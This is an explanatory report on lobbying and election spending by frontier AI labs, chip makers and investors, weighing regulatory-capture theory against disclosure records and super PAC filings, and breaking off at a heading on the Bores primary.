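# Lobbying by frontier AI labs and their investors: market protection, security arguments and the influence of finance on policy

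## What is market protection, and how could one tell that a company is seeking it?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like banks and drug makers, they lobby by paying staff and outside firms to persuade legislators and officials about the rules they work under. Their suppliers and investors also lobby. Critics charge that some of what they ask for is market protection, meaning a rule, or a refusal to make one, that raises a company's profits by keeping rivals out or making it more expensive for them to compete. The labs reply that advanced AI is dangerous and that governments should act before it does serious harm. The same rule could both reduce that danger and protect the labs from competition.

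A rule that enriches one AI company can hurt another, because they make money differently. Most frontier labs sell closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, paying by subscription or per unit of text. Their margins depend on customers lacking a cheap substitute. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, publish trained parameters that anyone with the hardware can download and run. They charge for hosting or support, or give the model away to attract customers to other products. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, earn money on every processor they sell, so they benefit when many developers compete and foreign buyers can order freely. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and profit from heavy use of almost any model. Venture investors buy shares in young companies and gain when those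 shares rise in value. A fund with stakes in fifty start-ups that build on cheap models wants different rules from a fund with one large stake in a lab. Some companies also fit several of these categories. Google trains frontier models, designs chips, runs a cloud and owns part of Anthropic, so it is often unclear whether a given rule would raise or lower its profits.

How a company raised its money may also affect its lobbying. Its capital structure is the mix of shares, debt and other claims that finance it, along with the rights attached to each. Lenders and suppliers with fixed contracts are paid first, and shareholders keep what remains. Suppose two labs each take in $10 billion a year, but one owes $2 billion in fixed payments and the other owes $9 billion. If a testing rule delays a launch and costs each lab $1.5 billion in sales, the first lab's surplus falls from $8 billion to $6.5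 billion, while the second lab's $1 billion surplus becomes a $0.5 billion shortfall. The second lab has far more reason to fight the rule, even if its managers hold the same views about safety. Control rights could matter as well, because an investor who can replace the chief executive or refuse to invest in the next funding round can press a political view without hiring a lobbyist. It would take evidence to establish whether the labs' actual contracts, with their long commitments to buy computing power, have any such effect.

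### How a rule can raise profits

The classic account is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers, for example, would like to suppress margarine), and legal backing for fixed prices. An industry with political power will usually prefer entry control to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

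Stigler illustrated the approach with the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The official defence of the quota was national security, since the country would need domestic oil in a war. Stigler could accept that goal and still point out that a tariff would have met it at lower cost, with the profits going to the treasury instead of the refiners. Any security argument for a protective rule can be tested the same way, by finding a policy that would give the public the same safety without the private gain and seeing whether the industry supports it.

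Stigler also tried a statistical test. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Trucks competed with railroads mostly on short hauls, so if railroads had shaped the limits, states with longer rail hauls should have allowed heavier trucks, and they did. The length of rail hauls, the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where road quality had no clear effect. Such correlations are suggestive at best. The laws of Texas and Louisiana offer a better clue. Both states set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Stopping near a second station does not make a truck do more damage to the road, so road protection does not explain the lower limit.

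Stigler's account leaves unclear why a firm would want rules that cost it money too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) offers an explanation from antitrust economics. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain at once, even if no rival ever leaves the market, whereas a firm that tries to ruin competitors by underpricing them has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. In the paper's example, a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

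Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take the market price as given. The dominant firm picks a price p, an output x and the strength a of some cost-raising strategy so as to maximise

px − C(x, a), subject to x = D(p) − S(p, a),

where C is its own cost, D is total demand and S is what the fringe supplies. A stronger strategy raises the fringe's costs and shrinks S, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm. The strategy pays if, at unchanged output, the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost. From the constraint one can work out that price rise: it equals the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) divided by 1 + ε/[(1 − σ)ε_s]. Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, while ε and ε_s are the percentage changes in demand and in fringe supply that follow a one percent change in price. With a share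 of one half, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the divisor is 2. A rule that adds a dollar to the rivals' cost per unit then lifts the price by 50 cents, and the dominant firm comes out ahead so long as the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own.

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, meaning that it does not vary with output. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs affect competition mainly through firms' entry and exit. A $5 million audit equals 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but a quarter of revenue for one with $20 million. Salop and Scheffman add that if raising rivals' costs also increases demand, consumers may end up better off even at the higher price, a qualification that later accounts tend to omit. Demand could rise, for example, if buyers trust a tested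 product more than an untested one.

Politicians seldom pass a law just because it would benefit a dominant firm, so the firm needs allies who support the law for more respectable reasons. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) names its theory after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell liquor when legal sellers cannot. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. He concluded that industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that they do best when they can seek it in response to a real public concern.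 In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he described the theory as "crude".

R Street, an American free-market think tank, has applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists scheme to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The scheme fits imperfectly because a frontier lab may warn of a danger and also sell the product that poses it, so it could play both parts. Even if a company would profit from a safety rule, that doesn't show whether the safety advocates are right about the danger.

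### What a finding of capture needs

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own efforts. Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although people now attach it to him. The most careful attempt to say what would prove it comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They ask for three things:

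- a model of the public interest, stated definitely enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, intended to bring about the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A rule that benefits a company may also benefit the public, so the company's gain alone does not show that it is seeking market protection or that the rule departs from the public interest. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show how both can gain. In it, a regulator sets minimum safety standards for the developer of a general AI model and for the specialist who adapts it to a particular use. Weak standards on the specialist alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no regulation. Suitable standards on both act as a mutual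 commitment that leaves both companies better off and improves safety and performance.

The fact that a company benefits from a rule is also weak evidence that it caused the rule. The company may have gained by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Any regulation redistributes income, so there will always be winners. Carpenter and Moss are equally wary of treating motive as proof. In their example, a son argued with his father days before the father was murdered, which is reason for the police to investigate him but not yet grounds to convict him.

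In 1927 American radio regulators refused to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, which benefited existing stations. Later scholars commonly attributed the decision to the quiet influence of those stations, which wanted no competition, but Moss and Carpenter report essentially no evidence for this in *Conclusion*, the final chapter of their book. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, as a way to keep costs down and reception good, so the stations did not need to capture the regulators to benefit.

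As its proponents admit, this standard misses lobbyists who leave no record. Much writing on AI uses a looser standard. For instance, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted corporate influence into 27 patterns and found 249 instances in 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025. This helps show how companies try to exert influence, but a count of instances cannot establish that they changed policy or that the public lost out as a result, which is harder to determine.

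Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if a regulation's benefits still outweigh its costs and the further loss from capture by enough to make the regulation worth having. The public then gets less than it should but more than it would get from no regulation. Capture is strong if the loss it causes makes the regulation no longer worth having, in which case government should repair the arrangement or scrap it. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

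Stigler described industries that wanted more regulation, but an industry can also capture policy by having rules removed, weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law or a federal agency overrides state rules on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators used it to exempt the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. Deregulation by elected legislators is harder to call capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish legislators for it. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably more common in the United States today than the building of entry barriers. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* mostly feared something similar for AI: absent or weak rules, or rules that favour some policy goals over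 others.

Corrosive capture does not always protect a company's market. A lab that gets a state safety law overturned saves money, but so do its competitors. Removing a rule protects the lab's market only if the rule would have helped rivals, as a requirement to let customers move their data to another provider might.

### Why AI may be prone to capture, and to false alarms

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), in the journal *AI and Society*, argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf on the roles of rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. These plausibly favour incumbents because officials must keep revising rules as the technology changes, developers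 know most about what their models can do, and only a few companies can afford the experts and lawyers to take part in every revision. Dickinson takes the risk of capture as a reason to avoid technology-specific statutes and rely on general law, such as liability for harm.

That conclusion holds only if the expected loss from capture exceeds what the rules would achieve. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on work by Nolan McCarty, note that regulators of a complex industry have to get specialised information from its companies, and so may seem to favour them even while pursuing the public interest. The complexity and unequal information that make capture of AI policy more likely therefore also make it easier to see capture where there is none.

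### A worked example

Suppose a legislature requires every developer whose training run exceeds a certain size to pay for an outside test of whether the new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to monitor how customers use the model. The rule is meant to serve a clear public interest, preventing a biological attack. Opponents would have to refute the claim that it lowers the chance of an attack by enough to justify slower releases and higher prices.

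The burden falls most heavily on small companies and open-weight developers. A large lab can easily absorb the cost of the test, and a lab that sells a closed model already handles every request on its own machines, where it can monitor them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that monitoring is often infeasible for open-weight developers, and that people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards, frequently with little computing power. For those developers, the monitoring clause is close to a ban. A fixed threshold also covers more firms every year, as smaller companies reach what is now the frontier. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of older rules with similar effects: proving that new drugs are safe and effective costs small innovators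 relatively more than large firms, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

Suppose the largest lab endorses the bill. An outsider could learn a good deal about its motives from its response to amendments. One amendment might exempt small developers or have the government pay for their tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a related proposal to aim regulation at large developers instead of at models or uses. If small developers cannot build anything dangerous, exempting them would not endanger the public, so a lab worried about weapons should accept the exemption, while a lab that wanted to burden its rivals would have reason to oppose it. But small developers may be able to copy a dangerous ability cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In that case a sincere lab would oppose the exemption too, and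 an outsider could not infer the lab's motive from its opposition until someone had measured that risk.

Other evidence includes whether the lab held the same position before it had rivals worth excluding, whether it kept that position when its interests changed, whether it has backed versions that would delay its own launches more than anyone else's, and whether it asks for the same thing in private. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that OpenAI lobbied in the EU to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which carries strict legal duties. Someone can sincerely favour regulation and dislike a particular law, so judging a gap between a company's public and private positions also requires examining its objections. Internal documents would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely get them. Many companies will turn out to have mixed motives,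 with managers who believe in the danger and investors who like the effect on competitors.

The legislature can decide most of what it needs to without determining the lab's motive. Suppose the rule's benefits are 100, its costs are 40, and the loss from clauses that burden rivals without improving safety is 20. The rule then has a net benefit of 40, even if the lab lobbied for it purely out of greed. If the loss from those clauses is 70 instead, the rule does a net harm of 10, even if the lab is entirely sincere. In either case, legislators can improve the bill by keeping the weapons test and removing the clauses that add no safety.

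## How much do the labs and their backers spend on lobbying?

Showing that an industry captured a policy requires showing that it acted to change the policy. Lobbying reports are the most regular public record of such action in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $1.97 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta, the largest spender among the technology companies, reported nearly $6 million. Since the first quarter of 2025, quarterly spending has more than doubled at OpenAI and more than quintupled at Anthropic. Both companies still spend very little for their size, but the reports omit many of the other ways companies influence policy.

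### What a lobbying report records

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists, and the outside firms they hire, to report their lobbying every quarter. A company gives a good-faith estimate of what it spent, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and its lobbyists' names and certain earlier government jobs. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House run the system. Since January 2025, they have exempted companies with in-house lobbyists that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and outside firms that earn no more than $3,500 a quarter from it.

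A more important gap comes from the definition of a lobbyist, which covers only someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who meets senators a few times a year will usually not be named, although the company should still include the cost of that time in its estimate. Policy staff who write papers and speak at conferences can also go unnamed. Under the act's own definitions, a company need not report grants to think tanks, advertisements that urge voters to call their representatives, or most lobbying of state governments.

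Election spending is separate from lobbying, and larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

The reported totals are not all comparable, because companies can choose between the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying and the tax code's. Anthropic (2026) used the act's definition in its report for the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia (2026) used the tax code's. The tax code's definition also covers grassroots campaigns, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010), and it covers attempts to influence state legislation, so Nvidia's total may include work that Anthropic would leave out. According to ProPublica, some organisations also include spending that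 does not belong in the report, such as state lobbying or other legal work.

### The figures

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash marks a missing figure, not zero spending, and an asterisk marks a figure that may cover more than the company's own report.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
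| Q1 2024 | 0.34 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Q2 2024 | 0.48 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Q3 2024 | 0.43 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | 0.51 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 | – | 8.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.62 | – | – | 5.8 | 3.2 | – | 4.5 | – |
| Q3 2025 | 0.92 | 1.18* | – | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 | – |
| Q4 2025 | 0.89 | 1.10* | – | – | – | – | – | – |
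| Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.6* | 4.4 | 0.66 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 4.36 | – |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | – | 5.9 | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an unofficial compilation. They match the $890,000 that OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the $920,000 that Legis1 gives for the third. Most of the figures for the larger companies come from press reports on the filings. Axios (2025) covers the first half of 2025, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) covers the third quarter, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's latest figure. Microsoft's $2.6 million comes from a list by the advocacy group Tech Oversight.

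Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it spent $3.1 million. Part of the reason is that the government was taking action against the company. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) describes its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then imposed export controls on the company in June, which took its models offline. A company in that position would hire lobbyists whether or not it wanted rules that burden its rivals, so the increase alone is weak evidence of market protection.

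Among investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has the most visible lobbying operation. It spent $660,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. That was about half of what Nvidia reported, but Andreessen Horowitz's total also covers lobbying on digital assets, in which it invests heavily. In the same quarter, Andreessen Horowitz paid $120,000 to the lobbying firm Miller Strategies, which has also worked for OpenAI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that raised their lobbying budgets in 2025, along with Meta, Alphabet, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD. Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less than in 2024.

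Companies also lobby through trade associations. OpenSecrets reported that the Data Center Coalition, which represents data centre developers, spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third. The coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

### Why published totals disagree

In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to only $4.42 million. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) give the same figures as the companies' reports.

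The $1.7 million gap was not the only one. The Project On Government Oversight counted about $37 million in lobbying spending by the three companies since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Subtracting the second and third quarters of 2026 leaves around $4.9 million for the first, about $1 million more than the $3.87 million in the three companies' reports.

The most likely explanation is double counting. An outside lobbying firm reports its fee as income, and the company that hired it has to include the same fee in its own expenses, as Akin Gump's *New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009) explains. Adding up every report that names OpenAI as the client therefore counts those fees twice. Ithildin appears to make this mistake when it adds $1.94 million of fees at three firms to the $5.01 million that OpenAI reported from late 2023 to the end of 2025, for a total of $6.95 million.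 If OpenAI followed the rules, the right total is $5.01 million.

Double counting may not explain the whole gap, however. According to Ithildin's figures, OpenAI paid those firms between $210,000 and $320,000 a quarter, less than a fifth of the $1.7 million. Unless OpenAI has since hired more firms, Anthropic and Nvidia would together have to pay about $1.4 million a quarter to make up the rest. That's possible, but confirming it would require the outside firms' own reports.

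The watchdog's growth rate of 23 percent is probably more reliable than its total of $7.5 million. If the watchdog counted the same way each quarter, applying that rate to the $4.42 million in the companies' reports gives about $5.4 million for the third quarter, without double counting. Comparing the $7.5 million directly with the $4.42 million would suggest a 70 percent jump, which almost certainly did not happen.

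Anthropic's 2025 figures have a similar problem. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million for the third quarter and $1.1 million for the fourth. Subtracting these and the first quarter's $360,000 from the annual total of $3.1 million leaves only $460,000 for the second quarter. Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026 would then be about four times that of the year before, but The Next Web describes it only as more than double. The Examiner's figures may therefore count some outside fees twice.

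Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $5.3 million in lobbying spending by Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026, while Axios gave $3.57 million for Google. Alphabet owns other companies, such as the robotaxi business Waymo, that can lobby under their own names, which may explain part of the difference. The table uses the narrower figures.

Issue One's widest tally covers 11 companies and their leading trade associations, which together spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 10 percent more than a year earlier. The subheading gives the period as April through June, but the reported daily average of $230,000 fits only the full six months. Adding the associations' spending to the companies' can count some money twice, because a company has to report the part of its dues that pays for lobbying. The effect here is small,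 since the two associations Issue One names spent only $500,000 in the second quarter.

### How many lobbyists there are

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 in the first quarter. Alphabet's total rose from 88 to 111 and Meta's stayed at 86, while the other four companies' combined total fell from 133 to 127.

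Most of these lobbyists work for outside firms. Anthropic's own reports for 2026 list seven lobbyists, Nvidia's lists five, and OpenAI's report for the end of 2025 lists four. In the second quarter, 31 of the 324 lobbyists worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Sharing a lobbyist gives two companies an easy way to find out where they agree, though it doesn't mean they want the same thing.

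Many of the lobbyists used to work in the government they now lobby. Four of Nvidia's five lobbyists had held government posts, including jobs at the White House, the Treasury and the office of the US Trade Representative. Anthropic added three lobbyists in early 2026. One had been the president's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had left a congressional office in January 2026. Spending figures don't reflect the advantage of knowing which officials will decide a question and what would persuade them.

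Counts of everyone who lobbies on AI are much larger. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. The number had grown by nearly 170 percent over three years. That total could include a hospital's lobbyist who raised AI in a single meeting, and some of the growth comes from existing lobbyists changing their label. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology lobbying group that has OpenAI among its partners, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

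Opponents of the AI companies also hire lobbyists. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants strong copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. It also found that an association of composers and music publishers paid more than Anthropic or Apple did. Apple reported $2.5 million of lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 alone, so that ranking makes sense only if Bloomberg Government's figures leave out most in-house spending or count only work on AI. These figures therefore cannot be added to the company totals.

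### What the companies lobby about

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists 12 numbered bills, up from three in the first quarter. The subjects include export controls on chips, distillation, Pentagon procurement, cybersecurity, energy, health care, children's safety and the effect of AI on jobs. The company also reported contacting the Commerce and Treasury departments, which it had not in the first quarter. These new contacts fit the timing of the export controls on its models.

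OpenAI discloses much less about its lobbying than Anthropic does. Its report for the end of 2025 names no bills and lists only broad subjects, such as "artificial intelligence, copyright", cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. In 2024 it named specific bills, including the NO FAKES Act on AI copies of people's likenesses. The difference in disclosure does not mean that Anthropic lobbied on more subjects.

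Nvidia's first-quarter report mainly covers trade, listing three bills on chips and remote access to them, and the export regulations. It also lists competition policy. Meta's second-quarter subjects included children's safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure. Microsoft's first-quarter subjects ranged from AI in education to tax and software patents. Amazon's subjects in mid-2025 included satellites, music licensing and telehealth. Each company reports a single total for all its subjects, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $5.9 million Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to lobbying on AI.

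It is also hard to infer a company's position from the subjects it lobbied on, because the form does not require it to disclose which side it took. Both Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which deals with export controls. Nvidia makes money by selling chips abroad, whereas Anthropic competes with foreign labs that could use those chips, so they may well have wanted opposite things. A company may also support a bill in general while trying to remove one clause.

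Lobbying on antitrust is even more ambiguous. Gold reported that AI labs lobbied on it in the third quarter of 2026. A lab might want permission to coordinate with competitors on safety, help against a larger rival, or protection from an investigation of its own conduct. The third would not require a change in policy, and only the first is obviously connected to safety.

Lobbying disclosures don't distinguish money spent asking for a safety standard from money spent opposing one, which weakens claims about what the whole industry's money is for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. Public statements, letters about particular bills and proposed amendments are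 better evidence of what a company wants.

### How large the sums are

OpenAI's reported lobbying spending was $2.99 million in 2025, up 70 percent from 2024. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026), so it spent about $230 on lobbying for every million dollars of revenue. The ratio was about twice as high in 2024, when revenue was $3.7 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

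The larger companies spend less on lobbying relative to their revenue. Meta (2025) reported revenue of $51.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so its $5.8 million of lobbying came to about $113 per million dollars of revenue. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to late July 2026, and its lobbying from April to June came to about $13 per million.

Lobbying can matter a lot to the companies even though these ratios are small. If a decision in Washington were worth $1 billion to OpenAI, the company would recover its entire 2025 lobbying budget by improving its chances of getting that decision by 0.3 percentage points. Because lobbying costs so little, a lab can expand it quickly without its investors noticing the expense, and the size of its budget is a poor guide to how much it cares about a rule.

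### The states and Europe

American states have their own disclosure systems, so a company's federal total can stay flat while it spends more in California or New York. Some state records cover committees rather than lobbyists. A California form that OpenAI (2026) signed on 22 January lists the company as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The form also traces the ownership of OpenAI's operating company to an entity whose members include Microsoft. The committee's spending is reported separately in its campaign reports.

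Organisations that lobby EU institutions enter a yearly estimate of their costs in the EU Transparency Register, usually as a range. The register covers more activities than the American act does, including communication campaigns and the commissioning of policy papers as well as meetings with officials. Meta could therefore report a higher figure in Brussels than in Washington even if it spent the same amount in the same way in both. Each entry covers a full financial year, so it cannot show whether a company increased its spending while a particular law was being negotiated.

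## How much do they spend on elections, and whom do they support?

AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI.

### Super PACs and nonprofits

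A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains that a super PAC cannot give money to a candidate or coordinate with a campaign. It buys its own advertisements instead, and it must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

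A "social welfare" nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) in the tax code, does not have to name its donors, but electing candidates cannot be its primary activity. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, people usually take this to mean that it must spend less than half its money on politics. It may give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor, so the people who funded the nonprofit remain anonymous.

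### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and favours light regulation under a single national framework that overrides state laws. It sends money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker based on FEC records, puts the network's receipts at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. These four people gave about 93 percent of the total.

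The network's own totals are higher. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money raised by its nonprofits, NOTUS (2026) reported. The super PAC's FEC filing for the year showed only $50.1 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes a total of $125 million to FEC filings, but this is hard to reconcile with the network's cash. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by then, which should have left at least $73 million. The whole network reported $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Citation Needed's lower figure fits that balance better, although it may miss some later gifts.

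The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. It spent half of that supporting Republicans, 28 percent supporting Democrats, and the remaining 22 percent opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York.

The businesses that received the money are harder to identify. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each group had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. It is up to the FEC to decide whether this broke the law.

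### Public First

The rival network wants stronger safeguards. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, is led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which is bipartisan. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

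Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gift to influence federal elections, but revealed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Journalists had first treated the gift as campaign money, as in Bloomberg's February headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

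The gifts may still help the network in elections. If politics has to stay below half of the nonprofit's spending, every Anthropic dollar it spends on public education lets it give the super PACs almost one more dollar from other donors. By Koltai's figures, the nonprofit had given the three super PACs $24.3 million by early November, and the public does not know whose money it was.

Some donors gave directly to the super PACs, which therefore had to name them. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about $2.15 million from five other people at the company. By late October the network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races, two-thirds of it in support of Democrats.

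Meta has its own committees, which had spent only $1.9 million by June 2026, most or all of it through Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists another $45 million in American Tech Excellence and $20 million in a California committee, both dormant at the time. A large unspent fund may still give a company some influence over state legislators, because they know the money could be spent against them.

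### Who gave the $180 million?

The Campaign Legal Center's September 2026 count of over $180 million includes gifts to nonprofits as well as super PACs. Its examples of donors are OpenAI and Anthropic among developers, and Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among individuals. The gifts described above can be partly split between companies and individuals. Individuals gave about $78 million: $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans and $3 million from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic itself gave $40 million.

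That leaves more than $60 million unexplained. Meta's $65 million would roughly fill the gap, which would mean companies gave more than half of the total. The watchdog may instead have used Leading the Future's own, higher fundraising figures, which would make individuals the larger source. Either way, the $180 million probably includes Anthropic's $40 million, so it does not measure campaign spending.

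There is little sign that OpenAI itself gave to Leading the Future. Citation Needed's list of the network's top donors attributes the OpenAI money to the Brockmans personally and does not include Altman. The Campaign Legal Center's announcement of the FEC complaint, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), refers to "the leaders of OpenAI", not the company. OpenAI could have given to Build American AI without anyone having to disclose it. But the common description of Leading the Future as OpenAI's super PAC goes further than the evidence, although a company's president who spends $12.5 million on politics usually has its interests in mind.

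### The Bores primary

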